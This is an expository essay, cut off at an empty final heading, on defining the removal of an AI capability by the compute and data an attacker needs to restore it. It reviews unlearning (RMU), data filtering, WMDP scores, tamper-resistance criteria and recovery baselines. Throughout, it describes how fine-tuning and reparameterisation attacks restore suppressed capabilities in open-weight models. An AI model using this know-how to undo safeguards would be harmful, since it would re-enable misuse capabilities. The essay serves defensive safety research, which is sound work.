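# Defining the removal of an AI capability by what it costs an attacker to restore it

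## What does it mean to say that a capability has been removed?

In AI safety, capability removal is the attempt to make an AI model unable to do one particular thing while preserving its other abilities. The usual targets are skills that would help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers disagree about what would count as success. Some propose that a capability counts as removed only if restoring it costs an attacker about as much as teaching it from scratch. This definition is indirect because of how language models acquire their abilities and what happens once a developer publishes one. To see why with a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a chatbot that knows no medicine.

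### Weights, training and release

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token by doing multiplication and addition with billions of stored numbers, called weights. Any information the chatbot has about insulin is spread across its weights, so nobody can look it up like an entry in a database. It gets there through pretraining, in which the developer starts with random weights, runs the model over text that often totals trillions of tokens, and after every batch adjusts each weight slightly to make the correct next token more probable. Fine-tuning continues the same process on much less data, for instance a few thousand polite conversations.

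Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares an OpenAI release of each kind. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month when the paper was written, because existing copies would keep working even if the company stopped offering the file. Anyone with a copy can also switch off any filter that ships with it and fine-tune the model on any data. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights and keep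 working when people try to change them.

### Refusal, suppression and removal

Suppose someone asks the chatbot how much of a common painkiller a child can take and gets no useful answer. The developer may have fine-tuned the model to decline. This is called refusal, and the model still has the knowledge, which a cleverly worded question can bring out without any change to the weights. In suppression, the chatbot produces nonsense about painkillers however the question is worded, but a short bout of fine-tuning restores its medical knowledge, including answers that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning texts. Removal is the remaining case, in which the chatbot has to relearn medicine from texts that teach medicine, about as slowly as a model that never had the knowledge.

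The literature draws these lines in different places. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, uses "behavioural suppression" for any model that only stops producing the unwanted outputs under ordinary prompting. It reserves "true forgetting" for a defence that holds even against someone with access to the weights, which it calls an open challenge. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) classes a capability as concealed if a prompt, password or other trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise, while accepting that light fine-tuning can restore some of what is counted as erased. This distinction is sensible for a company that never gives customers access to the weights. For an open-weight model, the distinction that matters is between suppression and removal, and it is much harder to determine.

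### RMU and data filtering

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen piece of knowledge or skill. One method that papers of 2026 still use as a reference point is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced. As text passes through a model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of that token at that point. RMU takes two collections of text, one on the unwanted subject (medical papers, for the chatbot) and one on anything else, and fine-tunes the model to make the following quantity small, averaged over tokens:

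$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(t_{\text{forget}}) - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_{\text{new}}(t_{\text{retain}}) - h_{\text{old}}(t_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h_{\text{old}}$ is the representation at one chosen layer of the original model, and $h_{\text{new}}$ is the representation at the same layer of the model being modified. The vector $\mathbf{u}$ is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets the distance along it. The first term moves the representation of a medical token towards a meaningless point, the second keeps the representations of all other tokens where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

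The direction of the random vector seems to matter little. Li and colleagues found that most of the effect comes from making the representations unusually large, so that later layers can no longer process them. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness, and unlearning still worked. RMU also adjusts weights in only three neighbouring layers, which led Li and colleagues to remark that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

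In data filtering, the developer leaves material on a subject out of the training data so that the knowledge doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens after filtering out biology that might bear on weapons. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for review. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the removal of medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which reduced medical ability by the same amount with less harm to other abilities. They report that filtering became more effective as models grew, and for their largest models they put the effect at a 7,000-fold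 compute slowdown on medicine. This figure expresses the result as an amount of work, where most papers would give a test score.

### What a WMDP score shows

The usual score comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the benchmark that Li and colleagues published together with RMU. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, including 1,273 in the biology part, WMDP-bio. Every question has four options, so random guessing yields 25%. RMU lowered the WMDP-bio score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, and that of the larger Yi-34B from 75.3% to 30.7%. Scores on MMLU, a general exam across 57 subjects, fell by only one or two points overall. But Zephyr's score on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the model lost a good deal of introductory virology along with the hazardous material.

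These numbers are only indirect evidence of danger. Li and colleagues deliberately left out sensitive information and asked about knowledge that leads to it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. They partly checked this proxy against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's accuracy on those was similar to its accuracy on WMDP-bio, both before and after RMU. In the researchers' view, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed to build a weapon, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps. O'Brien and colleagues add that WMDP-bio tests facts, while real biological work may also require reading images and using tools.

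The multiple-choice format also gives away some answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-bio, so they added a test on a reduced set of 868 questions, which excluded those that three other models could guess from the options alone. Moreover, a closed-book score measures only what a model can answer from its weights. Their filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the relevant passage was in the prompt, which is roughly the position of a chatbot with a search engine.

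### Why low scores and failed searches settle so little

Even a perfect exam would not show how easily a model could regain a capability. Suppose two chatbots both score 26% on a medical exam, one treated with RMU on medical papers and the other never trained on medical text. The score measures only their answers under one way of asking, so you could not tell from it whether a few minutes of fine-tuning would make the first a competent medical adviser again. A very low score may even be a sign of damage more than of ignorance. A model that had never encountered the subject but could read the questions properly could in principle use the lengths of the answer choices to guess, and score well above the 31% that RMU leaves.

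Li and colleagues also looked for the knowledge inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representations. On RMU-treated models, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which Li and colleagues took as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But when they fine-tuned an RMU-treated Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr, on cybersecurity texts, its WMDP score in cybersecurity recovered.

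Dingeto's more recent test has the same limit. It adapts a police method in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction. For a model, the test picks the answer option whose representation most resembles those of correct answers to questions the model is known to get right. Across eight models instructed to answer wrongly, it identified the concealed answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, against 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not know, which is good evidence that it can distinguish refusal from ignorance. After RMU, however, the reading falls to the level of a question the model never knew, so the test cannot distinguish a suppressed capability from an absent one.

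One plausible reason is that probes read representations, while much of a model's knowledge is stored in its weights and appears in a representation only when a suitable input elicits it. RMU garbles the input to the later layers, so those layers could still store facts about insulin intact but never receive an input that elicits them. More generally, a failed probe shows only that one method of extracting the information failed, and nobody can try every method.

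A successful search for a capability is stronger evidence than a failed one, because a single success shows that the capability was not removed. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning had shifted a model's representations at each layer and used those shifts to steer the model back. This recovered some of the lost knowledge, while comparable random vectors recovered much less. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how a model can retain a fact that its outputs barely reveal. The last stage of the model, which turns representations into words, can become insensitive to the fact, so that almost no information about it reaches the output. Changing this stage does not reduce the information in the representations, which depends on the earlier stages.

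### From contents to cost

Another approach is to define removal by the model's training history. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) would reserve "unlearning" for methods whose result is at least approximately equivalent to retraining without the data in question, and would call everything else suppression, editing or alignment. This standard is exact, but it has an awkward consequence, which the paper accepts. If medical papers also taught the chatbot some statistics, a chatbot that properly unlearned those papers must lose that knowledge of statistics too. A developer worried about misuse instead wants to keep the statistics and be sure that nobody can easily restore the medical knowledge.

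The developer also can't require that nobody ever restores the capability. A model with random weights can learn medicine, given enough text and computing time, so a model that has lost its knowledge of medicine can learn it again. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that resistance to tampering can only make this laborious. The developer can therefore only ask how much work it takes to restore the capability.

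This suggests trying to restore the capability and recording the resources used, instead of searching for hidden knowledge. By this measure, an attacker needs almost no resources to overcome refusal and few to overcome suppression, while restoring a removed capability takes about as much as teaching it for the first time. The test works wherever a remnant is in the weights and whatever form it takes, since any remnant that helps an attacker reduces the resources needed. However, a clumsy attempt at restoration makes the capability look harder to restore than it is. The test also needs a baseline that accounts for related knowledge, because a chatbot that knows biology and chemistry will learn medicine faster than a blank one even if every medical fact is gone.

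### Units of cost

Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the measures in use, and complain that the variety makes results hard to compare. Data is the text the attacker must obtain, which can be counted in documents or tokens. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of text. Compute is the total arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token.

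The heaviest fine-tuning that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their filtered models shows how the units relate. Each step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens. The whole run used 305 million tokens, which makes a little over 9,300 steps if every passage is full, in line with the 10,000 they report. The model went through the same texts twice, so an attacker would have needed only about 150 million distinct tokens. By the rule of thumb, the run took about $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, roughly 1/1,800 of the $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ used for the original training. It lasted 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors.

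The same attack sounds more or less reassuring depending on whether we describe it as ten thousand steps, 0.05% of the training compute, or less than a day on two rented machines. Steps are the most misleading unit, because doubling the batch size doubles the text and computation in each step. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The data may be the only expensive part of such an attack, and they consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

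## How is removal defined by the cost of relearning?

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to judge removal by an attacker's costs. They wrote soon after the weights of Llama, a language model that Meta had meant to share only with approved applicants, leaked onto a file-sharing network. Because licences and access agreements no longer help once weights leak, they argued for making the model itself so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker "would rather start from scratch".

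Henderson and colleagues call a model self-destructing if an attacker who fine-tunes it to restore the removed capability gets no further than they would by starting from random weights. The name is slightly misleading, since nothing in the model breaks during an attack. The model must also remain useful for other tasks, because otherwise a developer could meet the first requirement by releasing random weights. Henderson and colleagues give two criteria, one for attackers who have little data and one for attackers who have plenty.

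### The data criterion

Imagine an attacker who wants to turn the chatbot without medicine back into a medical adviser. The attacker has $n$ medical questions with correct answers and can't afford more. The data criterion compares the best exam score that this attacker can reach from the released model with the best score from random weights:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^{r}, D_n)\big)$$

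Here $\theta$ stands for the released weights, $\theta^{r}$ for random weights in a model of the same design, and $D_n$ for the attacker's $n$ examples. The function $f$ is one way of adapting a model, such as fine-tuning for a certain number of steps at a certain learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment). It takes weights and examples and returns new weights. The attack family $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the methods the attacker can try, so it is larger for an attacker with more resources. $\mathcal{M}$ is the adapted model's score on the harmful task. The formula uses the "max" because the attacker tries many methods and keeps the best result.

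Suppose training on 100 medical questions brings the released chatbot to a score of 55% and a model with random weights to 27% (both numbers are invented). The difference is 28 points, so the attacker has good reason to start from the released weights. If the difference is zero or negative, the released weights don't help the attacker, and by this criterion the capability is gone.

Henderson and colleagues average the difference over datasets of different sizes and require the average to be zero or less. This seems too lenient for a security claim. A release that raises the attacker's score by 20 points with ten examples and lowers it by 20 with a thousand would average zero and pass, even though it helps an attacker who has only ten examples. A safer criterion would require a difference of zero or less at every dataset size an attacker might plausibly have.

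### The compute criterion

With enough examples, even a model with random weights learns medicine. Both scores then end up at the same level and the data criterion shows no difference, although the released model may have got there in an afternoon and the random one in a month. For this case the second criterion fixes the score and compares the work:

$$\mathcal{E}^{p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{F}, \theta^{r}, p) - C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$$

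The recovery threshold $p$ is the score at which the capability counts as restored. $C(\mathcal{F}, \theta, p)$ is the compute the attacker uses to apply methods from $\mathcal{F}$ to the weights $\theta$ until one produces a model that reaches $p$. The random weights come first in this formula because less compute is better for the attacker, whereas a higher score was better in the other formula. A positive number in either formula is therefore the attacker's gain from using the release, and removal means a gain of zero or less. Henderson and colleagues do not fix a unit for $C$, but they mention FLOP, training steps, wall-clock hours and the number of settings tried.

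A release can pass one criterion and fail the other. With 500 examples, both the released chatbot and the random one might do no better than guessing, which meets the data criterion. With five million, the released chatbot might still learn medicine at a twentieth of the random one's cost. A developer who can't know which kind of attacker will download the model needs both differences to be zero or less. Both formulas also use random weights as the baseline, which is disputable for a model with extensive knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

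### Absolute and relative standards

Some definitions in this literature don't mention learning from scratch. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) distinguishes strong resistance, in which the model's harmful score never passes a threshold however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, in which passing the threshold takes at least a set number of training steps. Strong resistance is stricter than removal, because even a model with random weights fails it on any task that a model can learn.

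Weak resistance is attainable but means little until someone picks the number of steps. A developer could pick 100 and truthfully claim success. The comparison with random weights gives a number that the developer doesn't choose, though it depends on the task and the model's design. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* also requires that the model still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. This condition is useful because it excludes a model that resists medical fine-tuning only because it resists all fine-tuning.

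The Anamnesis Index, from research on unlearning in image classifiers, is also a relative measure. It divides the number of steps the unlearned model needs to get back to nearly its original accuracy on the forgotten images by the number needed by a model that never trained on them. The ideal value is about 1, and a value far below 1 means that the unlearned model relearns the images much faster than the other model learns them. A value far above 1 is a concern for privacy, where the model should look as if it had never trained on the data, because unlearning may have changed the weights so much that an observer could tell something had happened to the model. Slow relearning is not a problem for a developer whose concern is misuse.

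### An experiment with a very small model

Henderson and colleagues tested the data criterion on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies labeled with each person's gender and profession. Identifying gender stood in for a harmful task, because an oppressive government might want to identify members of a group from what they write. The model was meant to keep its ability to identify professions.

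The researchers had to make the harmful task harder before they could test a defence. In the original biographies, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining could give little advantage. The difference between the pretrained and random models would have been near zero with any defence, or with none. Replacing every pronoun with "they" or "their" gave the pretrained model a real advantage that a defence could remove. More generally, when a capability is easy to learn from scratch, a model can meet a relative definition of removal without offering any protection.

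Their defence, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), rehearses the attack during training. At each step, MLAC runs a simulated attacker who fine-tunes the model on gender for $K$ steps. It then adjusts the weights from which that attack began so as to make the following quantity smaller:

$$\ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_{k}$$

A loss is a number that is high when a model gives the correct answer a low probability. Here $\ell^{d}$ is the loss on professions, and $\ell^{h}_{k}$ is the loss on gender after $k$ steps of the simulated attack. Making the whole quantity small keeps the model good at predicting professions and makes it bad at predicting gender even after the simulated attacker fine-tunes it.

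When there are only two possible labels, a model can meet this objective by being reliably wrong. Its loss would be very high, but an attacker would only have to reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make the best possible correction to the outputs before they measured the loss.

After 50,000 steps of this training, Henderson and colleagues attacked the resulting model. Each attacker got a small set of biographies and 50 fine-tuning trials, in which an automatic search varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of steps and the choice of layers to leave untouched. The attackers could choose their settings using performance on the entire evaluation set, a considerable advantage for someone meant to have only a few examples. The researchers repeated the search six times with different random seeds and samples of biographies.

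At every dataset size, the blocked model's accuracy at identifying gender was nearly identical to that of a model with random weights. An older method, which strips gender from the model's representations without simulating any fine-tuning, made no apparent difference to the attackers. The simulated attacks could be much shorter than the real ones. Simulating 16 steps was enough for a near-random result, although the attackers fine-tuned for up to 1,000. The blocked model remained good at identifying professions and did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny when both had few examples, but this comparison favours the blocked model because its training had included the profession task.

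This result is good evidence that a model's weights can be set so that one skill is as hard to learn as from random weights while another stays easy, but it is weak evidence for broader claims. The model was tiny, the harmful task had two possible answers, and the attacks were all variants of ordinary fine-tuning. The defence also needs examples of the harmful task, so a developer has to know in advance what to block. Most importantly, the experiment tested only the data criterion. Henderson and colleagues left the compute criterion to later work, so the result doesn't show whether the defence would hinder an attacker who has many biographies and wants to save computing time.

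### Recovery time and certificates

A formulation from October 2026 makes the cost of recovery precise enough to prove theorems about it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, start with a single attack $A$, which fixes the weights the attacker trains, the training algorithm, the size of the steps and the way of drawing examples. The recovery time is the first step at which the loss is low enough:

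$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A) = \min\{\, t : \mathbb{E}_A[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon \,\}$$

As before, $\theta$ is the released weights, and $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps of the attack. $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the attacker's dataset. The recovery threshold $\epsilon$ is now a loss to get below instead of a score to exceed. $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the randomness in the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls below $\epsilon$, the recovery time is infinite.

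A single attack may simply be a bad one. The next step is therefore to take the fastest attack in a whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ and look for a number that lies below even that:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \;\le\; \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

The right-hand side is the recovery cost in steps. On the left, $\gamma(\theta)$ is a property of the released model that the developer can identify, such as how much its representations reveal about medicine, and $B$ is a rule that turns this property into a number of steps. If the inequality holds for every model in a stated class, $B$ is a certificate, meaning that no attack in the family, including untried ones, can succeed in fewer steps than $B$ gives. A certificate of one step is trivial, because a model that hasn't already recovered always needs at least one.

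Experiments can only give an upper bound on the recovery cost. If a tester restores a capability in 300 steps, the cost is at most 300 steps, but a better attack might need only 30. A certificate gives a lower bound, though whether anyone can prove one high enough to be useful is a separate, difficult question.

The formula takes the attacker's dataset as given, so it leaves out the cost of collecting medical texts. It also counts only training steps, and Rosati and colleagues note that a certificate about compute would have to account separately for any preparatory changes to the weights. The loss is measured on the attacker's own examples, which a model can memorise without getting better at questions it hasn't seen. A tester who cares about medical competence would therefore set the threshold on new questions.

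The definition doesn't mention random weights either. A certificate of relearning cost therefore amounts to a claim of removal only if the certified cost is about as high as the cost of learning the capability from scratch.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. Suppose that restoring medical competence, defined as scoring 60% on an exam, takes 5 GPU-hours from the original chatbot, which still has the knowledge but refuses to share it. It takes 40 GPU-hours from a version the developer modified to remove the knowledge, and 1,000 from random weights.

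The developer can truthfully report that the defence made the attack take eight times as much compute. But the attacker still needs only 40 GPU-hours instead of 1,000, which is 96% less. Under the compute criterion, the difference is $1{,}000 - 40 = 960$, far above zero, so the developer has increased the compute needed to restore the capability but has not removed it. A certificate of 1 GPU-hour for the modified chatbot could be true but would be nearly useless. The best possible certificate would be 40 GPU-hours, which would still fall far short of showing removal. The 40-hour attack rules out a certificate of 1,000.

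Published results often take the developer's point of view and compare one defence with another. O'Brien and colleagues describe their filtered models as more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models protected by the best post-training defences. This doesn't show how close either defence brings the attacker's cost to that of starting from scratch.

The verdict also depends on which expenses are counted. At an invented price of 2 dollars per GPU-hour, the attacker pays 80 dollars starting from the modified chatbot and 2,000 dollars starting from random weights. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the WMDP datasets and evaluations cost over 200,000 dollars to make. If both routes also required the same expert-written training material, at a cost of 200,000 dollars, the totals would be 200,080 and 202,000 dollars, and the saving would shrink from 96% to about 1%. In practice the modified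 chatbot would probably need much less material, so the data criterion has to be checked separately.

### What counts as recovered

This example depends heavily on the 60% threshold. The table adds two other thresholds, again with invented costs in GPU-hours.

| Exam score that counts as recovery | Original chatbot | Modified chatbot | Random weights | Saving with the modified chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
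| 35% | 1 | 2 | 2 | none |
| 60% | 5 | 40 | 1,000 | 96% |
| 90% | 9,005 | 9,040 | 10,000 | 9.6% |

The modified chatbot passes when the threshold is 35%, because a model can reach a score that low without learning any medicine, for example by learning to choose the longest answer. A model with random weights can learn such a habit almost as quickly as any other model, so the modified chatbot no longer shows a head start. The biographies with pronouns had the same defect.

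The 90% row assumes that the original chatbot never knew enough medicine to score that high. Everything between 60% and 90% is new material for all three models and takes each of them another 9,000 GPU-hours to learn. The difference between the modified chatbot and random weights is still 960 GPU-hours, but it is now a small part of a large total. If "about as much as learning from scratch" meant "within 10%", the capability would count as removed. It would also count as absent from the original chatbot, which saves the attacker just under 10%, even though nobody has removed anything from it.

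One way to check a proposed threshold is to run the test on the original model, before any removal, which should clearly fail. If it passes, the threshold is too low or too high to detect the capability the developer was trying to remove. The Anamnesis Index includes part of this check, because it sets the threshold a few percentage points below the original model's accuracy.

The choice of threshold can also decide whether a capability counts as recovered. Rosati and colleagues tested fine-tuning on a news classifier with four categories, defining recovery as 70% accuracy within 500 steps. In one setting, they recorded all five runs as unrecovered, although the classifier ended at 66% on texts it hadn't seen, where guessing would give about 25%. With a threshold of 65%, the same runs would probably have counted as successful attacks. Reporting the full curve of accuracy against steps, instead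 of a single recovery time, would show this partial recovery.

### Who pays for the failed attempts

Fine-tuning often fails because of a badly chosen learning rate or batch size, so an attacker may need many attempts. Suppose that each attempt on the modified chatbot takes 40 GPU-hours and that only one in 25 works. On average the attacker needs 25 attempts and uses $25 \times 40 = 1{,}000$ GPU-hours, the same as a single successful run from random weights. The saving is therefore 96% if we count only the successful attempt, and zero if we include the failures.

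The two formal definitions differ on whether the cost includes the search for a successful attack. The cost $C$ in the compute criterion includes it, because $C$ runs until the attacker finds a model that reaches the threshold. The recovery cost of Rosati and colleagues counts only the fastest attack in the family, not the search for it. Excluding the search is safer for an open-weight model, because attackers can share what they find. The first attacker may use 1,000 GPU-hours, but the settings that work fit into a short message, and everyone who receives them needs only 40 GPU-hours.

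A tester has to count steps the same way for both models being compared, whether that means counting all runs or only the fastest. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues scrubbed two news categories from BERT-tiny and then fine-tuned the model until it reached 75% accuracy on those categories with a loss of at most 0.5. They tried three learning rates and reported the fastest. The scrubbed model took 252 steps on average, while a model with random weights had not reached the threshold after 1,000 steps, when they stopped. Starting from the scrubbed model therefore saves the attacker at least about three quarters of the steps. If they had counted all three learning rates for the scrubbed model (about 756 steps) but only one run for the random weights, the minimum saving would have dropped to about a quarter, even though neither model had changed.

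The number of attempts also affects whether a tester finds an attack that works. If one attempt in 25 succeeds and the attempts are independent, a tester who makes ten will see only failures about two times in three, and will report that the modified chatbot withstood the attack. With 50 attempts, the number Henderson and colleagues allowed, the chance of seeing only failures is still 13%. A guided search should do better than independent guesses, but one that uses settings tuned on a different model may do worse. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that runs nine kinds of tampering attack on 21 open-weight models, therefore searches for good settings separately for each pair of attack and model.

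## What counts as learning from scratch?

Henderson and colleagues took "from scratch" literally and compared the released model with one that had random weights. For a language model, this may be an unreasonable comparison. A chatbot with no medical knowledge still knows English, arithmetic and a good deal of biology, all of which help it learn medicine. At least two other comparisons are possible, and the same model can pass one comparison and fail another.

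The random-start baseline is the cost of teaching medicine to a model with random weights. The never-exposed baseline is the cost of teaching medicine to a model that the developer trained normally but without the medical texts. A chatbot that meets this baseline is as hard to turn into a medical adviser as if it had never read any medicine, although its knowledge of English and biology still helps the attacker. The best-alternative baseline is the cost of the attacker's cheapest other route to a medical adviser, such as fine-tuning a different company's open-weight model. If a chatbot meets this baseline, releasing it doesn't make the capability any cheaper to obtain.

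The random-start baseline is also an upper limit on the recovery cost if the attack family includes overwriting the weights with random numbers, which anyone who downloads a model can do. For the same reason, the best alternative never costs more than a random start. The never-exposed baseline is not an upper limit, because the attacker usually has no never-exposed model to switch to. A defence can in principle make the released model slower to retrain than one that was never trained on the subject.

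### Why the baselines lie so far apart

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining saves. They fine-tuned pretrained models and worked out how much data a model of the same size with random weights would have needed to reach the same loss. When fine-tuning data was scarce, the extra data $D_T$ followed a power law:

$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

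Here $D_F$ is the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ is the number of weights, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the measurements. Pretraining therefore multiplies the value of each fine-tuning example by

$$\frac{D_F + D_T}{D_F} = 1 + \frac{k\,N^{\beta}}{D_F^{\,1-\alpha}}$$

If both exponents are between 0 and 1, this multiplier is largest when the model is big and the dataset is small. Someone who has downloaded a capable chatbot but has few medical texts is in this situation. With a multiplier of 50 (an invented number), 100 medical questions would teach the chatbot as much as 5,000 would teach a model with random weights.

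More computing power can't always close this gap. Hernandez and colleagues found that when the dataset is fixed, making networks larger eventually stops improving the performance of those trained from random weights, while pretrained networks keep improving, but more slowly. An attacker with few medical texts might therefore never reach the recovery threshold from random weights, which would make the random-start baseline infinite for that attacker.

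An experiment in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suggests how far apart the two baselines are. It compared models of about a billion weights trained with and without medical documents. The unfiltered model, starting from random weights, took roughly 21 billion tokens to reach a given loss on medical papers. The filtered model reached the same loss after further training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about 200,000 times fewer. This ratio overstates the gap somewhat, because most of the 21 billion tokens weren't medical and a model trained from random weights on medicine alone would probably need fewer. But even if the ratio were a hundred times smaller, the baselines would still differ by a factor of about 2,000.

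The gap also depends on how close the removed subject is to what the model keeps. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the term "transfer gap" for the most that pretraining could help on a new subject, given unlimited pretraining data. For the chatbot, this would be the benefit of pretraining on unlimited text about everything except medicine. Medicine overlaps heavily with biology, so the benefit is probably large, and a model never exposed to medicine would probably need correspondingly little training to learn it.

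*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, treats a short relearning time as a sign that an unlearned model has probably kept information. But a short time is weak evidence of this until someone has also measured how long a never-exposed model takes to learn the same material.

### The baselines in one small experiment

The scrubbing experiment by Rosati and colleagues included such a control. They trained BERT-tiny to sort news articles into world, business, sports, and science and technology, and it reached 91.7% accuracy on the world and business articles. They then scrubbed those two categories by pushing the model's representations of world and business articles towards those of randomly chosen articles from the other two, while training it to keep classifying sports and science correctly. Accuracy on world and business fell to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two categories.

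The control was the same pretrained BERT-tiny with a fresh classifier, and it had been neither trained on the news articles nor scrubbed. Every model went through the same attack, and the table gives the number of steps to recovery.

| Starting model | Steps to recovery | Accuracy on sports and science before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, never adapted to the task | 75 ± 5 | 34.1% |
| Scrubbed (three seeds) | 252 ± 67 | 96.3% |
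| Random weights | over 1,000 | 21.7% |
| Scrubbed (one seed) | 280 | not given separately |
| The same model after a reparameterisation | 25 | unchanged |

The scrubbed model took more than three times as many steps as the control, so it meets the never-exposed baseline. It fails the random-start baseline, as the earlier comparison with random weights showed. The capability therefore counts as removed under the first baseline but not under the second.

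For the last row, Rosati and colleagues multiplied some of the scrubbed model's weights by 32 and divided others by 32 so that every output stayed the same. Such rescaling can still change how fast a model learns. The rescaled model recovered in 25 steps, a third of the control's 75. By this comparison it fails both baselines, although it gave the same answers before the attack as the model that took 280 steps.

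The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody reparameterised the never-adapted control, which might also have recovered faster. An attacker budget that allows reparameterisation for the scrubbed model should allow it for the baseline too. The drop from 280 to 25 comes from a single seed, and both runs were fastest at the highest of the three learning rates tried, so a still higher rate might have reduced the 280. The drop is good evidence that the measured recovery cost can be far too high when the tester doesn't look for such changes, but weaker evidence about whether the scrubbed model really recovers faster or slower than the never-exposed baseline.

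The control is also an imperfect comparison, because its classifier was untrained and it was therefore much worse at sports and science than the scrubbed model. A closer equivalent would be a BERT-tiny trained only on sports and science articles. That model might learn the missing categories faster, since it can already sort news, or slower, since it has learned to put every article into one of two other categories. Rosati and colleagues also point out that "never adapted" refers only to the news dataset. BERT's original pretraining text may well have covered world affairs and business.

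None of this explains the difference between 75 steps and more than 1,000. Pretraining alone made BERT-tiny learn a task it had not been trained on at least 13 times faster, even though it is a very small model with little general knowledge.

### Random start

The main advantage of the random-start baseline is that it leaves little to dispute. A tester can produce random weights without any training, and the developer can't influence them by choosing which texts count as medical. A pass also supports the strongest claim of the three, because it means the downloaded model helps the attacker no more than random weights would.

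However, a chatbot that has never read a sentence about medicine fails the random-start standard, because its knowledge of English and biology would help it learn medicine. Since the chatbot has to stay useful, the developer can't meet the standard by destroying that knowledge, and would have to arrange the weights so that the model keeps it but can't apply it to learning medicine.

Henderson and colleagues achieved something like this for one two-way classification task in BERT-tiny, at least for attackers with little data. It looks much harder in a language model. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make certain facts about invented authors hard to teach to a two-billion-weight model that had never seen them. They applied existing unlearning methods in advance and then fine-tuned the model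 on the facts. After RMU, for instance, a score measuring how much of the answers could be extracted still rose during fine-tuning, from 0.032 to 0.257.

In a separate test, they identified the 10% of units in each layer that seemed most involved in learning such facts, and blocked all learning through them. The model's gain from fine-tuning fell by only 24%. This suggests that the ability to learn new facts is spread widely through the model, so a developer can't disable it in one place. Li, Wang and colleagues then developed a defence that resists fine-tuning better than the older methods, but a defence can outperform RMU and still fall far short of matching random weights.

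The cost of starting from random weights also depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. Li, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model also keeps its ordinary abilities, so an attacker who starts from random weights has to pay for an entire pretraining run. An attacker who wants only medical advice may not need the model to write poetry, and for that attacker a random start costs less, though the model still has to learn a language.

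### Never exposed

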